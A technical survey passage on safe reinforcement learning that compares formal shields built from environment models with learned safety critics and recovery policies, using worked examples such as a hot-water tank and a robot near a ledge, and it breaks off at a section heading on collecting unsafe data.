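# Learned safety critics and recovery policies as alternatives to formal shields in reinforcement learning

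## Formal shields and their learned substitutes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour toward actions that lead to more reward. An agent that does not yet know what an action does will sometimes try a harmful one, which can injure people or damage expensive robots. A shield is a component between the agent and its environment that overrides the agent when its next action would be dangerous. To make a formal shield, engineers supply a model of the environment and a written safety specification. An algorithm then computes a filter, with a proof that the filter enforces the specification if the model is correct. A learned shield is trained on recorded data, including recordings in which something went wrong, and has no such proof. People build learned shields mainly because good models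 are hard to get.

The simplest override is a hand-written rule. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter that spins its propellers to gain altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground, whatever its learned policy proposes. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. Amodei and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could write a rule against every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid. With a formal shield, the designers still have to write down the bad outcome, but an algorithm works out which earlier situations lead to it.

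### Basic terms

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count less. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy.

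The agent tries to learn a policy with the highest expected return but does not know the transition probabilities at the start. Designers can give harm a negative reward, but the agent typically learns from that penalty by causing the harm. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even after training, a penalty does not guarantee that the agent will always avoid unsafe actions.

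### From a written rule to a filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. Its running example, a hot-water tank, is simple enough to show the whole construction.

The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The agent controls the valve and must learn to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

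The designers first write these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". So G(level > 0) requires that the tank never run dry, and G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) requires that a valve stay closed for two more steps after it closes.

Both formulas are safety properties. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition that every infinite run violating a safety property begins with a bad prefix, a finite stretch after which every continuation violates the property. For example, a run up to the moment of overflow is a bad prefix. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a drone that has wandered for any length of time might still arrive.

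For every safety property there is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time and updates its state at each step. The tank's automaton must track how recently the valve switched, because the water level alone does not determine whether closing the valve now would break the three-second rule.

The safety abstraction is a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. For the tank, it contains the water level and the ranges of inflow and outflow, but leaves out the heater's energy consumption, which the agent has to learn about. Because the abstraction omits such details, building a shield can be feasible even when computing the best policy is not. The abstraction may be coarse, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment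 can do.

The algorithm then forms the product of the automaton and the abstraction. Each state of the product pairs the environment's abstract state with the automaton's state, which tracks how far the run has progressed toward breaking a rule. This turns a rule about sequences into a set of unsafe states. The tank's product has 602 states.

The algorithm treats this product as a game between the agent and the environment, with the environment as the opponent. It first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then adds every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move into the dangerous set, and it repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. The computation takes time linear in the size of the graph.

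The shield is now almost a lookup table that permits an action if every possible next state lies in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws water, and 99 litres is the highest level that the specification automaton treats as safe. A rule that reacted only to a full tank would still allow the valve to open at 94 litres and would act too late.

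At run time, a shield can act either before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe, which also works for an already trained agent that has no information about the shield.

The proof holds only if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The construction assumes this, so if the real tank ever does something the abstraction ruled out, the resulting state counts as a win for the agent in the game, and the algorithm plans nothing for it. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield does not protect against reaching a state that the model wrongly marks as harmless, and that no shield can ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

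### The ledge example

Risk is easier to calculate in a smaller problem. A robot moves along a line of four positions, numbered 0 to 3. Position 0 is a fall off a ledge, and position 3 is a safe dock that ends the episode when the robot reaches it. The robot starts at position 2 and has two actions. "Toward" always moves it one step toward the ledge. "Away" moves it one step away from the ledge with probability 0.9 and one step toward it with probability 0.1.

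Applying the game from the tank example here leaves only the dock in the winning region. At position 1, "toward" leads to a fall and "away" might also lead to one, so position 1 is dangerous. At position 2, "toward" leads to position 1 and "away" might too, so position 2 is also dangerous. A shield that forbids all risk would therefore block every action at the start, even though a robot that heads for the dock will nearly always get there.

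How nearly is a short calculation. Let x₁ and x₂ be the chances of an eventual fall from positions 1 and 2 if the robot always moves away. From position 2 the robot docks with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips to position 1. From position 1 it falls with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to position 2. So

x₂ = 0.1·x₁

x₁ = 0.1 + 0.9·x₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x₁ = 0.1 + 0.09·x₁, so x₁ = 0.1/0.91 = 10/91 ≈ 0.110 and x₂ = 1/91 ≈ 0.011.

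A formal shield computes these numbers from the model, without running the robot. At each position, it takes the minimum risk over the available actions rather than assuming that the robot moves away. Here, this means solving x₂ = min{0.1·x₁, x₁} and x₁ = min{0.1 + 0.9·x₂, 1}, and "away" attains the minimum in both. One standard method computes the risk over increasingly long horizons. The chance of a fall from position 2 is 0.01 within two steps, 0.0109 within four and 0.01098 within six, and it converges to 1/91.

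### Forbidding risk and bounding it

Shields with absolute guarantees treat every possible event alike, however improbable. Könighofer and colleagues call this view potentially too conservative, and on the ledge it rules out everything. The alternative is to accept some probability of violation. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this works in current software. The user writes the safety abstraction in PRISM, a modelling language for probabilistic systems, and adds a safety property and a threshold. Their library then computes the risk of each pair of state and action, defined as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible ever after. For the ledge the risks are these:

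| Position | Action | Risk of a fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | away | 1/91 ≈ 0.011 |
| 2 | toward | 10/91 ≈ 0.110 |
| 1 | away | 10/91 ≈ 0.110 |
| 1 | toward | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the shield permits only "away" at position 2. At position 1 neither action meets the threshold, so the library falls back on the safer one, which is again "away". Pranger and Könighofer tested the method on a similar problem, a grid beside lava where the agent slips with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agents reached high reward early and fell into the lava only a few times. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

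The threshold limits the risk of each action, but not the total probability of an accident. With a threshold of 0.12 on the ledge, the shield permits "toward" at position 2 and "away" at position 1. A policy that always takes those two actions moves back and forth between the positions, with a 10% chance of falling on every round trip. It never docks, so it eventually falls with probability 1, even though each action had a risk of only 0.11. Each action's risk is calculated assuming the safest behaviour afterwards, but the policy need not behave that way. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and accept it, because shields that account for the risks an agent has already taken tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

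Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do bound the total probability of violation. Their shield carries a violation budget, the probability of violation still allowed, and permits a choice only if the expected budget needed afterwards stays within the current one. If the robot has a budget of 0.12 at position 2, the shield allows one trip toward the ledge followed by "away" from then on, because the probability of violation is 10/91, or about 0.110. The shield blocks a plan that adds a second trip after a safe return, because the total would rise to 0.1 + 0.9 × 10/91, or about 0.199.

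Bounding the total risk also has a drawback, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove is unavoidable in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A shield that forbids all risk can guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone, but for any probability limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both. Their proof needs only five states. Suppose the agent is sent to one of two places with equal probability, each place offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one place is within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both is certain to kill the agent. When the agent tries to take the fatal action in one place, the shield cannot distinguish between these policies, because they differ only in the place the agent did not visit. The shield must either block a policy that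 is within the limit or allow one that exceeds it.

### When there is no model

Formal shielding requires a model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer's software automates most of the other steps, but they note that the model is still required. Their tool also currently handles only small state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states, but they expect real applications to require far more.

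A formal shield can still be possible when the transition probabilities are unknown. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) note in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that knowing which transitions are possible is enough for absolute guarantees. For probabilistic guarantees, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate each transition probability from samples, put a confidence interval around it, and compute the shield for the worst case within the intervals. They drew up to 20,000 samples per state-action pair from a simulator. In one version of Pacman, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level.

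These methods still assume that someone can list the states and say which are unsafe, which may not be possible for a robot that works from a camera. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, study a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. A spill is easy to see in a picture but much harder to define as a condition on positions and distances. Modelling how a soft bag and its loose contents respond to a pull is harder still. The model is most needed just before a spill, when the arm has yanked the bag too fast and can no longer keep the sweets in. Nakamura and colleagues judge both hand-derived equations and current simulators inadequate for such dynamics.

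A learned shield replaces each computed part with a trained one. The designer collects offline data, which are transitions recorded before the agent starts learning its task, with every constraint violation marked. A constraint violation is entry into a state labelled unsafe, and it usually ends the episode. The designer uses these data to train a safety critic, which replaces the risk table above and estimates the probability of a later violation from a state and an action. A task policy, which learns only from task reward, proposes an action. If the critic's estimate is at or below a risk threshold, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, a recovery policy, which learns to reduce the estimated risk, supplies the action instead. The agent therefore runs a composite policy, which is the task policy with the recovery policy's overrides. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues,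 2020) presents this design and applies it to a physical robot with camera input.

Newer filters for camera images often also learn a model of the dynamics and train the critic inside it. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, warn that such a critic inherits the model's errors and can be overconfident where an override is most urgent. In one of their simulations, a car enters a slippery zone where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in the training data, and the existing filters they tested failed to prevent a collision.

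In the ledge example, the designer of a learned shield would not know the transition probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The critic would have to approximate the fall probabilities, 1/91 and 10/91, using only a log of positions, moves and falls.

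## Training the safety critic

The critic learns from a log in which each state is labeled 1 if it violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. In most logs, nearly all the labels are 0. A 0 is also weak evidence about what comes next. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) points out that a state can satisfy every constraint while the current policy is already leading to a violation. Training propagates the information in the few 1s back to the states and actions that preceded them.

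### The recursion

The usual method is a recursion from *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), which Thananjeyan and colleagues adopted for Recovery RL. Let c be 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, and let γ be the risk discount, the factor by which a violation counts less for each step it lies ahead. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

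where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy takes there, and E is the average over both. In a violating state, c is 1, the second term vanishes and the value is exactly 1. In any other state, the value is the discounted average of the values one step later. The factor 1 − c is there because the episode ends at a violation, so no run can count more than one. With γ = 1, Q is therefore the probability that a violation ever happens. With γ below 1, a violation that is certain to come in k steps has the value γᵏ.

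Take the ledge robot that moves toward the ledge at position 2 and away from it at position 1, and let the risk discount be 0.5. Write q₁ and q₂ for the values of its actions at the two positions. Then

q₂ = 0.5·q₁

q₁ = 0.5·(0.1·1 + 0.9·q₂) = 0.05 + 0.45·q₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives q₁ = 0.05 + 0.225·q₁, so q₁ = 0.05/0.775 ≈ 0.065 and q₂ ≈ 0.032.

A computer can reach the same values by repeated substitution. It starts with 1 for a fall and 0 everywhere else, and each pass extends the estimated risk one step further from the ledge. The first pass gives 0.05 at position 1 and 0 at position 2, the second gives 0.05 and 0.025, and the fourth gives 0.061 and 0.031.

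This robot is certain to fall eventually, but with a risk discount of 0.5, a critic without any error assigns its starting state a risk of 0.032. With a discount of 0.99, the value would be 0.83. A discounted value depends on both how likely a violation is and how soon it will come, and at 0.5 the timing matters far more. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues found a reason not to set the discount too high. In their navigation tasks, a higher discount gave the critic more information about distant violations, but beyond some point the high values spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

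Papers also differ in where they put the label. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attaches c to the state that an action leads to, which removes one factor of γ. Under this convention the two values above would be 0.129 and 0.065, so a risk threshold copied from one codebase to another can represent a different level of risk.

### Fitting a network

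With four positions, anyone can solve the equations by hand. A robot with a camera needs a neural network that takes an image and an action and outputs an estimate of Q. For every recorded transition, Thananjeyan and colleagues compute the right-hand side of the recursion, which they call the target, and adjust the network to reduce the loss

½ · (Q(s,a) − target)²

The same action in the same state can have different outcomes, and squared error handles this correctly because the average of the targets minimises it. Suppose the log contains ten "away" moves from position 1, of which one ended in a fall and nine ended at position 2. Once the other values are correct, the target is 0.5 for the fall and 0.5 × 0.032, or about 0.016, for each of the others. Their average is 0.065, which is the correct value. A real log of ten moves could easily contain no falls, and the same procedure would then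 drive both values to zero.

The target depends on the critic's own output at the next state, so each update to the critic also changes the target. To keep this feedback from destabilizing training, Thananjeyan and colleagues compute targets with a target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. After each update, the target network's parameters move 0.5% of the way toward the critic's, or 0.02% in the tasks where a robot arm handles objects. The critic's last layer is a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the output is always a valid probability.

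They also train two critics and use the higher of the two risk estimates, whereas for the task reward they use the lower estimate. Both choices are meant to counter errors that a policy would exploit. The recovery policy searches for the action with the lowest estimated risk, so it tends to find actions whose risk the critic has underestimated. Taking the higher estimate adds some upward bias. If the two critics had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the higher estimate would be about 0.028 too high on average. However, the two critics learn from the same transitions, so taking the higher estimate gives little protection against a mistake that both make.

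### Whose future the critic predicts

The recursion contains a′, the next action, so the value of an action depends on who will be acting afterwards. On the ledge, with a risk discount of 0.5, the values for three different policies are these:

| Policy followed afterwards | "Away" at 2 | "Toward" at 2 | "Away" at 1 | "Toward" at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always toward | 0.0250 | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.5 |
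| Toward at 2, away at 1 | 0.0032 | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| Always away | 0.0026 | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.5 |

At position 1, the most careful action is to move away. The value of that move is about three times as high for a robot that is reckless afterwards as for one that is careful. At position 2, the ratio is about ten.

Srinivasan and colleagues saw that this creates a dilemma for data collection. A critic needs varied examples of unsafe events, and policies from early in training supply plenty of them because they act almost at random. But in such data, a safe action often comes just before an unsafe one, so the critic learns to rate the safe action as dangerous. They therefore define the critic's estimates for the policy that results when the critic filters out unsafe actions. The training target for a safe action then assumes that the filter will keep later actions safe too.

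Recovery RL's critic predicts what will happen under the composite policy, so it can detect risk that builds up through repetition. For the robot that moves back and forth, the correct undiscounted value of "toward" at position 2 is 1, whereas the formal shield's risk table lists 0.110.

The drawback is that the critic raises needless alarms while the task policy is still clumsy. The composite policy is then clumsy too wherever the critic lets the task policy act, so the critic assigns high risk to states that a competent policy could easily handle. For the back-and-forth robot, the undiscounted value of "away" at position 2 is 0.1, although the risk would be only 0.011 if the robot kept moving away. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield would reject the best action available at the start. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads, concludes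 that they are very dangerous and therefore avoids them, never getting the practice that would correct this belief.

Zhang and colleagues criticize Recovery RL on this point, describing its critic as predicting what happens under the task policy alone. Thananjeyan and colleagues, however, define it as a critic of the composite policy, and *RECREG* (2026), a later recovery-based method, interprets it the same way. The criticism still applies in a weaker form, since the task policy is part of the composite and starts out untrained.

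The critic also has to predict the future of a policy that depends on the critic, and on the ledge this circularity can leave no correct answer. Suppose the task policy always proposes "toward" at position 2, the recovery policy always moves away, the threshold is 0.12 and there is no discounting. If the shield permits the proposal, the robot is certain to fall eventually, so the correct value is 1 and the shield should reject it. If the shield rejects the proposal, the robot always moves away. A single step toward the ledge would then carry a risk of only 0.110, so the shield should permit it. A critic that keeps learning would alternate between permitting and rejecting the proposal. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) address a similar circularity in a system where one value function combines task reward and safety.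 A tiny change in that function can switch the preferred action, which changes the safety values abruptly. They make the safety critic learn much faster than the combined function, so that its values are nearly correct for the current policy before the policy changes, and they prove that learning converges in problems with finitely many states and actions.

### SQRL

Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, has two phases. In the first, the agent practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot. It filters its actions through the current critic and prefers those with an estimated risk just below the threshold, so that the data cover the boundary of acceptable risk. In the second phase, the agent learns a harder target task. It samples several actions from its policy, discards those above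 the threshold and chooses among the rest in proportion to their probabilities under the policy. If none passes, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk, so SQRL has no separate recovery policy.

All the experiments were simulated. In a navigation task called "drunk spider", an agent with noisy movements can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer path around them. The Minitaur, a four-legged robot, first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. A robotic hand first learned quarter turns of a cube and then larger ones. During the second phase, the agent trained with SQRL fell in 1% of drunk spider episodes. The Minitaur fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with the same algorithm but no critic. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method tested, though it became better at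 turning the cube without a critic. These rates exclude failures in the first phase, when the agent was free to fall, so they measure how safely it learned a second task after learning the first one unsafely.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the first phase covered every state and action that occurs in the second, that a safe action always exists, and that any transition into failure has either zero probability or a probability above the threshold. The ledge violates the last assumption at a threshold of 0.12, because a slip at position 1 causes a fall with probability 0.1. They state that they do not make these assumptions in their experiments. Their code also departs from the theory in a step central to the method, sampling the next action for the targets from the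 unfiltered policy, because the critic is so pessimistic early in training that it rejects most safe actions.

### Predicting the recovery policy's future

The critic in DEA-RRL, Zhang and colleagues' method, predicts what will happen if the recovery policy takes over after the proposed action, so its predictions do not depend on the task policy. It is meant to identify dead ends, states from which every policy eventually reaches a violation. A car too close to an obstacle to brake in time is in a dead end, even before it hits anything. An agent that avoids dead ends can explore all other states, and any stricter boundary would also exclude some safe ones.

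In a deterministic environment where a violation always follows within H steps of entering a dead end, the value under the best possible recovery policy is at least γ^(H−1) in every dead end and exactly 0 in every safe state. Any threshold between these two values therefore separates dead ends from safe states. Randomness removes this gap, and the critic then has the same blind spot as the formal shield. In the ledge example, with no discounting and a threshold of 0.12, a critic of the always-away policy approves each step toward the ledge, so it never stops the back-and-forth robot.

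Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on five simulated navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard test suite, with thresholds chosen to make the methods similarly safe. Three of the tasks gave these results:

| Task | Method | Average reward | Violations in training | Violation rate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | Recovery RL | 1.2 | 408 | 7.8% |
| PointGoal1 | DEA-RRL | 14.1 | 236 | 3.5% |
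| CarGoal1 | Recovery RL | 1.8 | 1,006 | 4.3% |
| CarGoal1 | DEA-RRL | 15.4 | 786 | 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | Recovery RL | 7.0 | 546 | 22.0% |
| DoggoGoal1 | DEA-RRL | 7.0 | 706 | 4.8% |

DEA-RRL had fewer violations during training in four of the five tasks and far higher reward in three. Recovery RL overrode the task policy much more often, which fits the account of needless alarms. But the two methods differ in more than the choice of policy. DEA-RRL also freezes its critic once the task begins, which gives the task policy a stable environment to learn in. And it fits the critic with an asymmetric loss that favors the safest recorded actions, so the critic never has to evaluate actions missing from the data. When Zhang and colleagues gave Recovery RL a more similar training procedure without that loss, it became less cautious but still intervened often. So the choice of policy probably accounts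 for only part of the improvement.

Because the critic and recovery policy don't depend on the task, designers can attach them to a task policy trained elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues did this with a policy that had learned PointGoal1 without any safety measures. DEA-RRL's critic and recovery policy overrode it on 28% of steps, and Recovery RL's on 55%. *ProSh* (2025) also builds its shield on a backup policy's critic. Its safety guarantee includes the critic's error as an explicit term, so the guarantee is limited by the critic's accuracy and tightens as data accumulate and the error shrinks.

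### Raising the estimates on purpose

Any critic trained on finite data will make some errors, and overestimates and underestimates do different kinds of harm. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why these errors matter more for safety than for reward. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, so an error that shifts all its estimates by the same amount is harmless. A safety critic's estimates have to fall on the correct side of a fixed limit, so if they are all too low, dangerous actions pass.

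Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build an upward bias into the loss. They adapted it from conservative Q-learning, a method that keeps reward estimates low when an agent learns from recorded data, and reversed the sign. The critic minimises

α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current policy's actions) + ½ · (Q − target)²

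with the last term averaged over the data. The minus sign means that the critic lowers its loss by raising the estimates for actions the current policy would choose, while the other average pushes down the estimates for actions in the record. Where the policy behaves just as the record does, the two cancel. The weight α sets the strength of the effect.

The effect is easy to compute if the critic can set each value freely. Suppose an action makes up a fraction β of the recorded actions in some state, and the current policy chooses it with probability π. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

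Q = target + α·(π/β − 1)

Suppose the ledge log contains 90% "away" and 10% "toward" at position 2, the new policy chooses each half the time, and α is 0.01. The estimate for "toward" then rises by 0.04, from 0.032 to 0.072. This is the intended caution about an action that the policy chooses often but that is rare in the data. The estimate for "away" falls by about 0.004, from 0.003 to below zero. The estimate for a single action can therefore fall below the target, although the average over the policy's choices never can. This is a weakness in a shield, which has to approve or reject one action at a time.

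Bharadhwaj and colleagues use this critic both to filter actions and to constrain how the policy learns. The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimate. For the policy after each update, they prove that with high probability

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)²

χ is the failure rate that the designer allows, and ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as the agent collects more data. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates, so a more pessimistic critic makes the bound smaller. The last term covers the change from the old policy to the new one. In it, δ limits how far one update can move the policy, and ε is the largest change in expected risk that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state.

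The last term can easily push the bound above 1, where it rules out nothing because a probability never exceeds 1. For example, with a discount of 0.99, a policy-change limit δ of 0.01 and a largest advantage ε of 0.01, the term is √0.02 × 0.99 × 0.01 / (0.01)², or about 14. Overestimation could cancel the term, but Δ would have to be 0.14, fourteen times ε. Smaller updates would also reduce it, but bringing it down to 0.1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005. The formula is still useful because it shows which quantities matter and that a discount close to 1 magnifies every error.

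Another of their theorems bounds the total number of failures during training. If the designer tightens the allowed failure rate on a suitable schedule, this total grows at most with the square root of the number of samples. The bound also grows with the number of states and actions, so it provides no guarantee for a robot with continuous positions and motor commands.

The experiments are better evidence for the method than the bounds are. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it in five simulated environments, averaging each result over only four runs. In two environments, a point-shaped agent and a car each had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, either without toppling it or without pushing it out of a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for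 safe exploration, at similar or better task performance. Two of the earlier methods also got close to zero failures, but much later than the conservative critic.

The agent still failed sometimes when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the allowed failure rate to zero. They attribute this mainly to the critic's large errors early in training, which their theory does not account for. In these runs, the agent started without any labelled failures, so it had to fail a few times before the critic could learn anything. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk of failure helps little while the estimates are close to random. After about 500 episodes, the failure rate dropped below the specified limits.

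### How much pessimism

Later work mostly keeps the deliberate upward bias but tries to apply it more precisely. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to their average, so the estimate rises most where they disagree. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four critics and computes each target from the higher of two drawn at random, a rule adapted from Recovery RL. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) pushes the average estimate above a chosen floor only for actions that are known to be unsafe or are missing from the data.

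Disagreement between critics seems to be a warning sign of failure. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent balances a pole on a cart and hands control to a safety policy when an ensemble of critics predicts danger. All of its failures in this task came after it handed over control too late, and in a typical failure the critics disagreed sharply just beforehand. The results also varied a lot between training runs. With the best safety policy the agent made no mistakes in three runs, and with the worst it made more than 25.

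Too much pessimism about safety reduces reward, an effect that *COP-Q* (2026) measured on simulated robots with speed limits. A method with a single cost critic exceeded the allowed cost on three of the robots, which suggests that it underestimated the danger. Two methods that raised their cost estimates had almost no violations but earned far less reward. COP-Q avoided both problems by accounting for how errors in the reward and safety estimates vary together, so it gives up less reward for the same caution.

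### Labels over a fixed horizon

A critic can also learn without the recursion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) labels every state in each recorded run by whether a failure followed within the next H steps. The critic then learns to predict these labels by ordinary classification, so no target depends on its own output. Its estimate is also easier to interpret than a discounted value. For the back-and-forth robot at position 2, the probability of a fall within four steps is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, while the discounted value is 0.032.

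As the policy improves, failures become rare in new data, and a critic trained mostly on recent successes can lose its ability to predict them. Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples in a separate memory and draw a fixed share of each training batch from it. They also train several critics and combine their estimates, giving extra weight to the most pessimistic. Their full system corrects actions slightly instead of switching to a recovery policy. In simulation, a four-legged robot facing random pushes and rough ground stayed on its feet more often with this system than with the two methods they compared it with.

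The horizon replaces the discount and is just as hard to choose. The best value was 25 steps, or half a second. With shorter horizons, the critic missed falls that developed slowly. A horizon of 50 steps made the critic harder to train and often too cautious on unfamiliar ground, and the extra interventions sometimes caused more falls.

### Learning a margin instead of a probability

All of the critics so far learn from labels of 0 and 1, so a robot that misses an obstacle by a millimetre generates the same label as one that misses it by a metre. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, uses distances instead. The designer supplies a margin h(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in failures. As *CrossSafe* (2026) defines it, the value of a state is the worst margin that the system will ever reach from there if it acts as well as possible:

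V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, so the critic identifies the same dead ends that DEA-RRL is designed to detect. Exact solutions become impractical as the number of state variables grows. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy et al., 2019) proposed approximating them with reinforcement learning. The filter for the robot arm and its bag of sweets is a method of this kind.

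The equation needs one change before a network can learn it reliably. Repeated substitution in the original form may not settle on a single answer, so the learned version adds a discount:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·min{ h(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

Each pass now multiplies the difference between any two candidate solutions by at most γ, which guarantees convergence. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses an equation of this kind and notes that it approaches the exact one as γ approaches 1. At lower values of γ, discounting can shift the boundary between safe and unsafe states. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) presents a different recursion that also converges but does not shift the boundary, and its numerical results agree closely with exact solutions.

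This scheme is harder to apply when transitions are random. If the margin on the ledge is the position minus 0.5, a fall has a margin of −0.5 and the dock has a margin of 2.5. If the critic treats each slip as an opponent's move, positions 1 and 2 both have the value −0.5, and the shield forbids everything, just as the strictest formal shield did. If the critic averages over slips instead, as Rao and colleagues' recursion does for random transitions, it is too permissive. For a robot that always moves away, the value at position 2 is 1.5. The average value after a move from position 1 is then 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1.3, which is above the present margin of 0.5, so position 1 has the value 0.5. It counts as safe because the large margin at position 2 outweighs the fall in the average, yet the robot falls from there 11% of the time. A critic that estimates the probability of failure is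 the better choice where failures come more from bad luck than from bad control.

Reachability critics also require the designer to define a distance to failure, which is usually harder than detecting a failure such as a robot falling. Bharadhwaj and colleagues count this requirement among the assumptions that their own method avoids. The distance lets the critic learn from near misses. Rao and colleagues report almost no violations at test time on simulated control tasks, even under adversarial disturbances. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022) used a reachability critic to shield a robot that navigates indoors by camera, as training moved from a simple simulation to a more realistic and more dangerous setting. However, replacing the exact solution with a learned one gives up the proof of safety. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) shows that an agent restricted to actions approved by the exact value function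 never leaves the safe region, but notes that its own learned approximation does not by itself guarantee safety.

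## Collecting unsafe examples, and what the critic misses without them

A careful controller can easily record many safe transitions, but recording unsafe ones means letting something go wrong. Somebody must first define "wrong" in a form that a computer can check.

### Labelling violations

A violation is usually defined by a yes-or-no test on the state. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose binary labels for Recovery RL because people can supply them more easily than graded costs. In their navigation tasks, hitting an obstacle, a wall or the edge of the workspace counts as a violation. In Object Extraction, a simulated gripper must lift a red block out of a group without toppling anything, and the constraint is violated if any object tilts by 15 degrees. A simulator can run either test exactly. For their physical robot, a surgical research arm that had to steer its tip past obstacles, they trained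 a neural network to recognise collisions from the arm's current readings and joint position. If that network misses a collision, the log records a violating state as safe.

When accidents are too rare to learn from, near misses can serve as the unsafe examples. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar trained a ship-steering policy on about two years of position records from the Singapore Strait. They labelled any moment when another vessel was within 555 metres as a close encounter. A program can apply this rule to old records without human review, and it finds many examples. In the busiest fifth of the scenarios, the human captains had a close-encounter rate of 30%. The learned policy lowered this to 26% and reached its destination 88% of the time. One competing method cut the rate to 11% but never reached the destination. However, the rule gives a slow, deliberate pass the same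 label as a narrow escape, and the data do not show which close encounters could have ended in a collision.

### Where the unsafe data come from

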